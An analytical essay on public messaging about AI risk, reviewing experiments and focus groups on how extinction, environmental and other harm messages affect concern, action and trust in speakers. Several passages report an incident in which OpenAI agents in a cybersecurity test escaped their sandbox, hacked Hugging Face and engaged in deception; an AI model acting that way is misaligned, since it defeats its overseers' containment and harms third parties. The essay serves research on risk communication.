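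A text about energy use made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general, by about a third as much as it changed their views of AI's effect on the environment. This resembles the spillover between heat waves and floods in climate messages. People also became slightly more pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives and work, but those two results disappeared when Brodeur and colleagues left out their statistical controls.

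The positive text had a spillover effect too. It was about energy efficiency in buildings, but it raised people's stated willingness to pay for a chatbot subscription by 8 points. People seem to put a smart heating system and ChatGPT in the same category, so a campaigner who talks about one harm may affect opinions about AI as a whole.

### From concern to action

People may also be most alarmed by one harm but find another most worth acting on. *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, Transformer's article about a protest march in London, cites research by Social Change Lab that found autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. The environment ranked highest on the lab's mobilisation index. Protesters at the march, which had about 300 people at its peak, often raised data centres and water use.

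Extinction messages likewise seem better at raising concern than at prompting political action. In experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe. Such warnings may also change what people do in private. In a September 2026 Opinium poll described in LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*, almost one in four British adults said that warnings about a threat to humanity had led them to use AI less or stop using it, though most of them had only cut back. The poll followed weeks of such warnings from people inside AI companies.

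Some of these people may have been losing interest in chatbots anyway, but their answers suggest that frightened readers have options other than politics. They can use chatbots less, for example, without believing that a petition will work. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, too, the negative text had a larger effect on the intention to use AI than on support for regulation.

The clearest evidence on the gap between concern and action comes from an experiment on another subject, new British restrictions on protest. In *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest*, Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 3,493 UK adults to one of five kinds of message about the restrictions or to an unrelated text. They work at Social Change Lab, and the Joseph Rowntree Reform Trust paid for the study. They used more than 30 texts for each kind of message so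 that the result would not depend on one piece of writing. Afterwards, participants could click through to a real petition or a tool for contacting their member of parliament.

All five kinds of message made people more favourable to protest rights, but only one increased the share who clicked, by 2 percentage points. That message described successful protests, such as campaigns that kept a hospital department or a library open, and it had the smallest effect on attitudes. Messages about companies using the courts to stop protests changed attitudes towards the restrictions most, mainly by making people angry. They also made people say they were more willing to act, but did not increase clicks.

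In the protest study, the message that worked by making people angry changed what they thought and what they said they would do, but not what they did. This complicates the finding that anger predicts action on AI. Ostarek and colleagues suggest that anger is better at bringing people in than at keeping them involved, and they propose combining it with evidence that campaigns can win, though they have not yet tested this.

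The lab thinks the successful message worked because it made people believe protest could make a difference and feel that the laws might affect them personally. Together, these beliefs statistically accounted for about 63% of the message's effect. The lab did not assign the beliefs at random, so this percentage is less certain than the effect itself. The explanation still makes sense, since 83% of people in the UK support the right to protest on issues they care about, but 73% think protest rarely or never makes a difference.

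The same explanation could account for the gap between the environmental and extinction messages in the AI trial. A resident who objects to a data centre can go to a planning meeting, and the council can refuse permission. A reader of an extinction message may not know whom to write to, or may doubt that one signature would affect companies on another continent. On this view, extinction messages fail because they leave people feeling powerless, and adding an achievable demand or a past success should help. An advocate could test this cheaply by showing half of the readers an extinction message alone and the other half the same message plus a paragraph about a treaty or safety law that campaigners helped to win.

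Political labels may also discourage people from acting. In a preregistered experiment, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and recorded signatures on real Change.org petitions. They found widespread pessimism and little knowledge of AI and automation, and concluded that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people. A campaign that presents AI as one party's cause could therefore lose signatures even where the public shares its concerns.

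### What happens to trust in the messenger?

None of these experiments reported whether a message changed people's trust in whoever gave it. The American ranking compared unattributed messages. The British trial reported results for willingness to act, emotions and petition signatures, while Battiston and colleagues measured knowledge, beliefs, demand for policy and signatures.

Brodeur and colleagues came closest, asking respondents how much they trusted scientists, the news and social media, but they used the answers to adjust their estimates of the messages' effects. They also randomly varied whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the text, which affected only one of the many outcomes, the preference for an AI-enabled fridge. This shows that the two speakers were about equally persuasive, but not whether either lost trust.

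The omission matters most for environmental messages, which did best in the British trial. Claims about AI's water use are often wrong outside particular towns, so a campaign that follows the mobilisation index could lead with the claim most likely to need a correction. A signature on the day of the survey would count as a success even if the signer read the correction a week later and stopped listening to the campaign.

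A better trial would attribute each message to a named campaign group and ask participants how honest and competent the group seemed. A week later, researchers would show some of them a news report correcting an exaggerated figure, then repeat the questions and offer a second petition. A message that won more signatures the first time but fewer the second would be a poor choice for a campaign that expects to ask again. Researchers could use the same design to test messages that combine several harms, such as the script in Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), which moves from jobs and data centres to AI as a threat to humanity.

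## What happens to concern when several AI harms compete or are combined?

The public rarely hears about one AI harm at a time. Someone may read about a new data centre and see a warning about human extinction on the same day. Critics of extinction messages say these messages make present harms seem trivial. Some campaigners believe that worry about one AI harm increases worry about the others, and they put several harms into one message.

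### The claim that extinction distracts

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The next month, the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and responds to. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords also said that exaggerated fears about human survival must not distract policymakers. The Lords committee did not rule out a catastrophe, however.

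*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sets out the argument that a preoccupation with unlikely but enormous risks takes limited talent, funding and attention away from harms that are already happening, often to marginalised people. For example, if a senator's office has one free week and uses it to study superintelligence, it can't use that week to look into hiring software that rejects qualified applicants. Critics can hold this view without believing that extinction is impossible.

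Many critics add that extinction talk suits AI companies because it makes their products sound powerful, and because rules written for future machines may not restrict today's products. In Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender also complained that too many AI publications come from company laboratories or from academics with disproportionate industry funding.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes several steps in the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In one version, this talk increases hype and investment, which then distract from work on present harms. But ChatGPT may have caused the investment, which then made people worry about where AI was heading. The paper accepts that technology executives could distract from present harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves.

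Critics and defenders can also mean different things by "less attention", either a smaller share of coverage or fewer stories. Suppose a newspaper runs 10 stories a week about AI, 8 of them on present harms. Extinction warnings then make AI a bigger subject, and the paper runs 20 stories a week, 10 of them on present harms. The share on present harms has fallen from 80% to 50%, but the number has risen by two. Those harms would have lost coverage only if the number had fallen.

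### What extinction headlines did to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract individual readers. They ran three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

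Three groups of participants each saw five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about its present harms, and the third about its benefits. Other participants saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in tone.

Participants then rated catastrophic risks, present harms and benefits on up to three measures: capability (how likely AI was to cause the outcome or be capable of causing it), likelihood (the chance of it happening within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did). The table gives the effects of the extinction headlines, in points on the scale shown. The p-values in the last column are corrected for the number of tests, which matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses.

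| Rating | Experiment and scale | Effect | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
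| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven estimates for present harms were positive, the opposite of what the distraction claim predicts, though only one of the six was clearly distinguishable from chance.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of present harms in May, which just missed the 5% threshold after correction. In June the same rating rose slightly (95% confidence interval about −0.18 to +0.40). Averaging the two results gives a fall of roughly 0.15 points (interval −0.36 to +0.05), so a small distraction effect on this rating is still possible. Differences between the experiments may also have affected the results. Half of the May participants were British, and each May participant rated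 only one randomly chosen statement of each type, while the June participants rated them all.

Participants also rated present harms above catastrophic risks on capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had seen. But participants in June rated the impact of both kinds of risk, and of AI's benefits, about the same. This is surprising if one of the possible outcomes is human extinction. One possible reason is that someone who gives biased hiring software an 8 on a ten-point scale has little room to rate a catastrophe higher. Some people may also have rated the impact of a catastrophe lower because they didn't expect it to happen.

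The ratings show that respondents thought present harms more likely, but none of the three measures how worried people are. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi nevertheless says that respondents were "much more worried about present risks".

The ratings also didn't require participants to choose between risks. A participant could give both kinds of risk a 9 and still always pick the one about extinction when asked to sign one petition or fund one charity. Hoes and Gilardi included rankings and a petition in their earlier experiments, but in their article they judge the distraction claim by the ratings. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also a poor approximation of months of news coverage.

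Most importantly, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the participants in the experiments did not assign reporters, award grants or schedule hearings. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that an influential policy agenda can make documented harms less visible. This could happen even if no ordinary reader cared less about those harms. Hoes and Gilardi claim without qualification in their article's title that the narratives do not distract. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

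### Money, searches and laws

The available records, which mainly cover 2023, show little sign that extinction warnings took resources from work on present harms. If they had, some sign should have appeared after the spring of that year, when the warnings suddenly became prominent.

In 2021, the Ford Foundation, a large American charity, gave $570,000 over five years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, a rise from about $114,000 a year to about $443,000. That November, ten American philanthropies announced that they would spend more than $200 million on present harms. But foundations take months to approve a grant, and nobody knows what they would have given without the extinction warnings.

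Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose after the warnings. After controlling for general interest in AI, weeks with more searches about existential risk had more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and fewer about copyright, by about 0.3 standard deviations in each case. For most of the other topics and people in the model, the relationship was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Search data can't isolate the effect of extinction talk, because a single news event can prompt searches on several subjects at once.

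Both sides can cite policy. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous future systems. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and has argued that extinction talk shifts money and legislative attention, called the order "quite comprehensive". But at the UK government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to present harms. That may have been a sensible division of labour, but a critic could fairly reply that the prime minister attended the summit and not the other processes.

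*Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 papers on AI safety and found that only 28 of them (1.3%) were about catastrophic risk, so work on extinction can hardly be crowding out other subjects in the field. But none of the papers named Black communities, and safety research is overtaking research on AI ethics in mainstream venues. Present harms may therefore be neglected, as critics say, but because of technical work on topics like jailbreaks (tricks that get a chatbot to ignore its rules) rather than a focus on extinction.

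Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, said when Hoes and Gilardi's article came out that he had been wrong to fear that attention to some AI harms would distract from others, and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thinks the fear has proved unfounded both for individuals' opinions and for the work of coalitions that lobby on AI. In his view, people focused on AI safety and those focused on AI ethics have often benefited from each other's efforts, for example on Biden's executive order, while mostly refusing to work together.

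The main reason to expect worries about AI to reinforce one another is that learning of a new danger from AI seldom makes the old ones seem safer, and a rule that makes companies report accidents is useful whether the accident is a biased decision or an escaped system. Brodeur and colleagues' text about energy use fits this view, since it also made readers more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity. The political agenda can also grow. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research on civil rights, climate and gun rights in which public campaigns got a subject onto the agenda, though we can't tell from that research which subjects lost their place.

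Concern about one harm is less likely to reinforce concern about another when the remedies differ. Money for checking hiring software will not pay for research on controlling superintelligence, and a fix for one chatbot's behaviour may even make it easier to release a more dangerous successor. When causes are combined, opposition to one can also spread to the other. Some people who worry about extinction complain that politicians now associate the word "safety" with campaigns about bias and stop listening when they hear it. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes four ways in which the two camps deal with their differences: confrontation, disengagement, coexistence in separate compartments, and building bridges while remaining critical. Harms are most likely to compete for attention when the people working on them choose confrontation.

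### Several harms in one script

No participant in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments read headlines about both extinction and present harms, so the experiments can show whether one worry displaces another, but not what happens when a campaigner presents both. The most detailed recent attempt at a combined message is in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) by Engagious, a US firm that tests political and commercial messages. In a dial test, participants continuously register their reactions as they listen, so Engagious can see which phrase changed their reaction and then ask why.

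The firm held two rounds of groups, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Its recommended script begins with present problems, namely jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy. It then describes a real incident, followed by future catastrophes in which people use AI to do enormous harm or to control others, or AI itself becomes a threat. It ends with six rules, including government testing of AI systems, a "kill switch" for crises and more say for citizens over data centres.

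In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious summarised the incident for its script as an OpenAI model escaping its "sandbox", hacking others and engaging in deception.

Engagious had expected that talking about familiar problems first would earn enough credibility to bring up catastrophe. In July this did not work on conservatives, who found the future risks implausible. In August, after adding the story of the Hugging Face break-in, the firm reported that participants "no longer" saw the future problems as fearmongering. Most had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. The firm concluded that campaigners need a real example of harm to make catastrophe plausible.

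That conclusion is reasonable and fits Trippenbach and colleagues' suggestion that extinction messages fail because people can't connect them to anything they have experienced. But the groups cannot prove it, because Engagious changed several things at once.

| | July | August |
|---|---|---|
| Reason given to fear catastrophe | Warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei | The Hugging Face break-in |
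| Claim about AI's effect on its users | It makes people dumber | It is dehumanising |
| Resemblance to science fiction | Not openly acknowledged | Openly acknowledged |

Each of these changes could have helped. Conservatives had found the three executives unconvincing, so cutting them might have been enough to improve the script. The claim that AI makes people dumber had also done badly, because participants who used AI did not think it had made them dumber. Since that claim contradicted their own experience, it may have weakened whatever came after it. The admission that the danger sounds like Hollywood may have preempted an objection, and Engagious suggests that it gave people a familiar reference point.

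The firm also did not randomly assign people to the old or new script. The August participants may have differed from the July ones, or may have seen more alarming news by then. A proper test would randomly assign people to two scripts, identical except that one contained the Hugging Face story and the other a different passage of the same length. To learn whether present harms should come first, the firm would also need to test a script that began with the incident, which it did not do in either round.

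Engagious' write-up gives no group sizes or dial scores, so readers can't judge how large the "sizable persuasive effect" was. Liasson (2026), reporting on another of the firm's projects for the US public radio network NPR, noted that a focus group is not a poll, though it can help explain why voters feel as they do. Worry about AI was already common before the break-in. Michigan Public (2026) reported in May that most voters in a set of swing-voter groups feared AI's effects on jobs and humanity and wanted the government to step in. One said he would ideally like the technology shut down.

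The write-up gives less emphasis to its July finding that participants supported the six rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign for only those rules might therefore leave out catastrophe, its most disputed claim. The Hugging Face story would matter more to a campaign to halt AI development, since few people would accept a halt to save jobs or keep power bills down. Even after hearing the story, conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and, as in July, preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general.

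The write-up does not name a client, so it is unclear who paid for the groups. Engagious' *Swing Voter Project* describes the firm as a consultancy that refines messages for clients, and lists NPR as a partner in a separate monthly series. A sponsor that campaigns for regulation would have good reason to want accurate results, because it would have to use the script, but also a reason to publish only the encouraging ones. The firm also tested an opposing script about AI's benefits, and participants did not believe many of its claims. An industry campaign would presumably replace the arguments that failed with better ones.

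### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested how the number of harms a speaker blames on AI affects people's trust in the speaker. One of the closest studies is *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a preregistered experiment on health advice from chatbots. It compares a generic disclaimer with fuller warnings, some specific to health and some explaining why the errors happen. It measures trust in the AI and people's confidence in deciding whether to rely on it, but not trust in whoever gave the warning.

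The missing test could use a statement from a named campaign group that blames AI for one, three or six harms. At each length, half the respondents would read carefully worded claims and half overstated ones. On electricity, for example, the careful version might say that data centres accounted for most of the cost of one regional power auction, and the overstated version that AI is the reason everyone's bills are rising. Because both versions would cover the same harms, researchers could separate the effect of how well the evidence supports a claim from the effect of which harm it describes. Each of the six harms would also have to be tested alone. Otherwise, a difference between one harm and six might only reflect which harm the researchers chose to present alone.

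Two more groups of participants would serve as comparisons. One would read only the campaign group's description of itself, to measure baseline trust. The other would read about all six harms from the campaign group, with no cause named, to test whether a long list is itself tiresome.

Afterwards, respondents would rate the group's honesty and competence and say whether they would read its next warning. They would also say how worried they were about each harm and divide 100 hours of a legislature's time among the six. Dividing the hours would make them trade one harm off against another, which Hoes and Gilardi's ratings did not, so a single experiment could test both whether harms compete and whether combining them reduces trust.

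If a campaigner lost as much trust by making six careful claims as by making six overstated ones, listeners would be reacting to the habit of blaming AI, and more thorough fact-checking would not prevent the loss. If only the overstated claims reduced trust, campaigners could keep naming many harms as long as they described each one accurately. The older studies of dilution and of the number of claims do not show which is more likely, because they did not test a campaigner who blames everything on one cause.

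The design has eight groups. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between any two requires about 1,570 people in each, or 12,560 in all. Testing whether overstatement worsens the effect of going from one harm to six by 0.1 standard deviations requires twice as many people in the four groups involved, which raises the total to about 18,800. At an assumed $5 per questionnaire, the study would cost $94,000, and repeating the questions a week later would at most double that. For comparison, Riccardi reports in *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028* that Tomorrow Together, a Democratic political organisation, is starting a research programme on how to talk to voters about AI with an initial $1.1 million.

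## Does it matter who gives the warning?

Most tests of messages about AI left out the speaker or imitated a newspaper's style. Outside an experiment, a warning that "AI could end humanity" may come from a professor, an executive who sells AI systems or a campaign group that needs donations, and listeners have different reasons to believe or doubt each.

### Competence and honesty

Listeners have to judge whether a speaker knows the truth and whether the speaker would tell it. An AI company's chief engineer may know more than anyone about a system's dangers but have good reason to keep quiet, while a frightened parent may be sincere but wrong. *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) uses a common questionnaire that splits honesty into integrity and goodwill. Respondents rate a speaker's competence (expert, competent,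 intelligent), integrity (trustworthy, honest, sincere) and goodwill (sensitive, concerned about society, caring about society).

People usually give more weight to a warning that goes against the speaker's interests, because they see no selfish motive for it. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) describes it as well established that people trust speakers less when they seem to serve their own interests, and can trust them more when they speak against those interests.

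Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that a product is dangerous. Its maker would lose sales by warning people, so it would warn them half the time if the product were dangerous and only 5% of the time if it were safe. A competitor would warn them 90% of the time if the product were dangerous and 60% if it were safe. By Bayes' rule, a warning from the maker should raise the listener's estimate to 81%, and one from the competitor should raise it only to 39%. The greater effect of the maker's warning depends on the listener believing that the maker really would lose sales by giving it.

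### Scientists who take sides

Many climate scientists avoid arguing for policies because they fear it would damage their credibility. Kotcher and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* In summer 2014, they told 1,235 American adults about a fictional Dr Dave Wilson, described either as a climate scientist or as a television station's chief meteorologist. Each participant read one of six Facebook posts in which Wilson promoted an interview he had given. In one post he reported that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere had reached 400 parts per million. In others he discussed the risks and benefits of several policies, called for action without saying what kind, or argued for lower emissions from coal-fired power stations.

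One of the researchers wrote in The Conversation that Wilson's credibility suffered only when he called for more nuclear power stations, a loss Eos described as slight. The post about coal also named a policy, so naming one doesn't explain the loss. According to IFLScience, the paper suggests that some readers may have doubted Wilson because they wrongly believed that nuclear power is a major cause of climate change.

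The experiment could have missed small losses. About 206 people read each post, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.28 standard deviations between two posts. Participants saw a post about an interview rather than the interview itself, and none of the posts was openly partisan.

Beall and colleagues showed 2,453 participants a newspaper opinion piece featuring the same invented scientist, on flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Some participants read only about the danger, while others also read a mild proposal or a divisive one. For flu, the mild proposal was to put up signs about hand washing in restaurants and public buildings, and the divisive one was to require everyone to have a flu jab each year. Proposing compulsory jabs lowered the scientist's rating by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale, or about 0.27 standard deviations. The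 divisive proposal on severe weather raised his rating by 0.26 points, and those on marijuana and climate change had no detectable effect. Beall and colleagues corrected several figures in 2019, but every significant result remained significant.

Participants agreed more strongly that Wilson wanted to persuade people to act than that he was giving his scientific evaluation of the evidence, but they still rated him as fairly credible. Our expectations of a speaker may matter more than whether we notice the attempt to persuade. Beall and colleagues describe an experiment by Rabinovich, Morton and Birney in which a persuasive message raised trust among people who had come to believe climate scientists aim to persuade, and lowered it among those who believed they aim to inform.

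Cologna and colleagues (2021) surveyed about 900 people in the United States and Germany. One of the researchers reported in Scientific American that most respondents in both countries wanted climate scientists to become more politically engaged. 74% of the Americans and 70% of the Germans supported scientists advocating specific policies. According to van Sebille and colleagues' summary of the study, advocacy made an imagined scientist seem less objective but no less honest, and more likely to be acting in society's interest. Calling for a law may therefore lower a scientist's rating on one question about trust and raise it on another, and a single overall rating can hide both changes.

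In January 2025, van Sebille and colleagues gave 996 Dutch adults a text by an invented professor about replacing garden tiles with plants. In the neutral version he explained the effects on the climate, and in the other he also told readers to get rid of their tiles. Readers of the second version rated him slightly more credible, mostly because he seemed more sensitive. His ratings for expertise and trustworthiness did not detectably differ, and readers did not feel more called to act. However, the researchers also found a small polarising effect, with people less worried about climate change rating the professor lower when he advocated. Gardening is an easy subject for advocacy. This professor also said that he had removed his own tiles, so some of his gain in credibility may have come from following his own advice.

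According to Lancaster University's *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change*, a 2026 review led by Samuel Finnerty found no consistent evidence that advocacy strengthens or weakens scientists' credibility, and the effects depended on the context. The experiments suggest that unpopular proposals are riskier than advocacy in general, so a computer scientist could probably call for safety tests on AI systems without losing much credibility. Calling for a ban on systems that many people use every day might be riskier, like calling for compulsory flu jabs.

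Comparable tests with AI researchers are scarce. The closest may be *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey that randomly assigned AI experts one of four passages. One was by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook; one by Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had warned about other technologies; and one by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a *Wired* article that didn't mention extinction. Each writer made a different argument, so any difference in responses could be due to the writer or the argument. The participants were also experts, so their responses are a poor guide to the public's.

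### Company leaders

When the chief executive of an AI company warns that AI could kill everyone, some people take it as candour, because the warning seems to go against the company's interest. Others take it as advertising for the product's power or as a bid for favourable rules, either of which could help the company.

AI companies' warnings may hurt their own sales, and if they do, that is a reason to think the warnings are sincere and to take them more seriously. A 2026 Fast Company article argued that the companies' constant talk of danger was probably one reason the public had soured on their products. It compared this talk to an imagined iPhone launch in which Steve Jobs dwelt on the harm the phone might do to attention spans and democracy.

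Company leaders also say they owe it to the public to disclose risks. When Dario Amodei made his forecast about entry-level jobs in May 2025, he told Axios that those who produce the technology have a duty to be honest about what is coming. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, included a section on misuse that covered the risk of people using the system to make bombs or dangerous chemicals. A company that knew of such risks and kept quiet would deserve more criticism than one that published them.

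The executives continue to build what they warn about, which is a problem for this reading. Van Sebille and colleagues cite experiments by Attari and others in which climate scientists lost much of their credibility when people learned that the scientists had large carbon footprints. AI executives often answer that if they stopped, less careful rivals would carry on. That may be true, but a company that simply wanted to keep going would give the same answer.

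In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would limit access to Mythos, its new cybersecurity system, because criminals might misuse it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called this "fear-based marketing". A company that calls its product too dangerous for general release also implies that the product is very powerful, and most customers can't check that claim without access. Companies may risk even less business by warning about a future superintelligence, since such a warning gives customers no reason to cancel their current subscriptions.

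Altman had an interest in belittling a competitor's product, so listeners should discount his accusation too. Soon afterwards OpenAI released its own security tool and restricted access to it. Either it had adopted the marketing that Altman mocked, or it had found that the worry was reasonable. OpenAI's agents later broke into Hugging Face, which showed that at least some of the danger was real, though a true warning can still be good advertising.

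The third reading comes from critics of the industry. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies found a way to avoid regulation by drawing attention away from present harms and towards future ones. The article contrasts this with the approach of American cigarette executives, who decided in December 1953 to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research, as other industries later did.

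Kayser-Bril's main evidence is the timing of the warnings. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in developing new language models, and Kayser-Bril says none of them kept to it. Earlier government documents on the risks of AI, such as a 2016 American one and a 2021 European one, had not mentioned the collapse of society. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the wording of the extinction statement that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and moments later praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed. In his account, the warnings made present harms look small and the companies look like the only ones able to control AI.

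This shows that the companies could have benefited, but not that they gave the warnings for that reason. Kayser-Bril himself thinks a secret agreement is unlikely and suggests that executives noticed the story was working and kept telling it. Many who called for the pause were academics with no AI company to protect. The AI Act, passed in 2024, also put extra duties on makers of the most capable general-purpose models, which a company trying to escape regulation would hardly have wanted. The argument for a self-interested motive is stronger when an executive warns of catastrophe in general but opposes each specific law.

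Listeners can judge a warning partly by what the speaker gives up. An AI company's warning is harder to dismiss as advertising if the company also delays a profitable product or accepts inspections it cannot control. Suspicion is more reasonable if the company asks only for voluntary rules. An executive may also have several motives at once.

How listeners interpret an executive's warning affects their concern about AI and their trust in the company differently. Someone who sees the warning as advertising may decide that the system is powerful and the executive manipulative, and so worry more about AI but trust the company less. Someone who sees it as a bid for favourable rules may distrust the company and also dismiss the danger. Either suspicion could explain why warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei failed to convince the conservatives in Engagious' focus groups.

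### Campaigners

Campaigners have no AI product to sell, but they have donors and often political allies. Beall and colleagues cite research by Critchley in which people saw university-funded scientists as more benevolent than privately funded ones, whom they thought more interested in personal gain. In a small survey by Fiske and Dupree, people's reasons for distrusting climate scientists included the scientists' pursuit of research money and a liberal agenda, while reasons for trusting them included their wish to educate the public and save humanity.

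AI-safety groups are open to similar suspicions. Many have received money from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, so a critic can argue that the groups serve Anthropic against its competitors. A group can reply that it also campaigns for rules that would bind Anthropic, which should reassure a fair-minded listener that it isn't serving the company.

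Ideology can affect how people judge a speaker even when the speaker isn't advocating anything. In Kotcher and colleagues' experiment, conservatives rated Wilson as less credible whether he advocated or not. They may have inferred whose side he was on from his subject alone, in which case more neutral wording would not have made him more credible to them.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a Harvard event in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among 89 people who answered surveys before and after, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the self-described experts, none raised their estimates and 20% lowered them. The attendees chose to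 come, and there was no comparison group. The survey questions were about the risk, not the speakers, so the results can't show whether newcomers raised their estimates because of the arguments or because they trusted the people making them.

National surveys on AI tend to ask about trust in governments, companies and AI systems rather than in the groups that warn about them.

### Why people rejected the 2023 statement

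Another way to look for distrust of the messenger is to examine why people reject a warning. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) released its extinction statement in May 2023. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a survey in which 1,101 Americans said what they thought of the statement and why. The researchers then sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed by reason, and an explanation could count under more than one.

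| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical form | 0.6% |

Distrust of the signatories isn't among the reported reasons. The researchers included a reason that only two people gave, so they would probably have reported distrust if it had been common. The closest example was someone who thought "these people" watched too many science-fiction films, which is a criticism of the signatories' judgement more than their honesty.

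But the statement, as Rethink Priorities quotes it, doesn't include the names of its signatories, so respondents who had missed the news had nobody in particular to distrust. If they had seen the names of company heads, some might have said that the signatories wanted publicity. People also don't always know why they disagree, so someone who disliked technology executives might have written about climate change instead. The sample also wasn't weighted to match the US population.

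The results are better evidence about the message than about the messenger. Many people objected to the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics, and some of them may still have wanted action on AI. Respondents younger than the median age were more likely than older ones to say that other problems mattered more (43.3% against 27.8%), often with climate change in mind. Some of the other objections reflect the technology of 2023. One person pointed out that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could not even take dictation reliably.

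### Trust, perceived risk and regulation

Surveys find that people who trust AI companies less see more risk in AI. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed survey answers from 1,099 American adults in mid-2023. Perceived risk correlated at −0.39 with trust in AI companies and −0.43 with trust in AI systems. The table shows how each attitude was related to support for regulation, controlling for the other attitudes and people's backgrounds. A figure of 0.49 means that people one standard deviation higher in perceived risk were 0.49 standard deviations higher in support.

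| | Slowing AI development | Banning some advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in government | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | None detected |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.18 | −0.16 |

The relationship between trust in government and support for slowing or regulating AI depends on how trust is measured and which other kinds of trust are taken into account. On the simplest question about trust, people who trusted governments more were less supportive of slowing AI down (a correlation of −0.28). On a broader index, which also covered whether governments had the power to regulate AI, the correlation was close to zero. Bullock and colleagues found a positive relationship only after controlling for trust in companies and AI systems. Among people with similar levels of trust in both, those who trusted government more were more supportive of regulation.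 The controls change the result because people who trust governments tend to trust companies as well, and trust in companies goes with less support for regulation.

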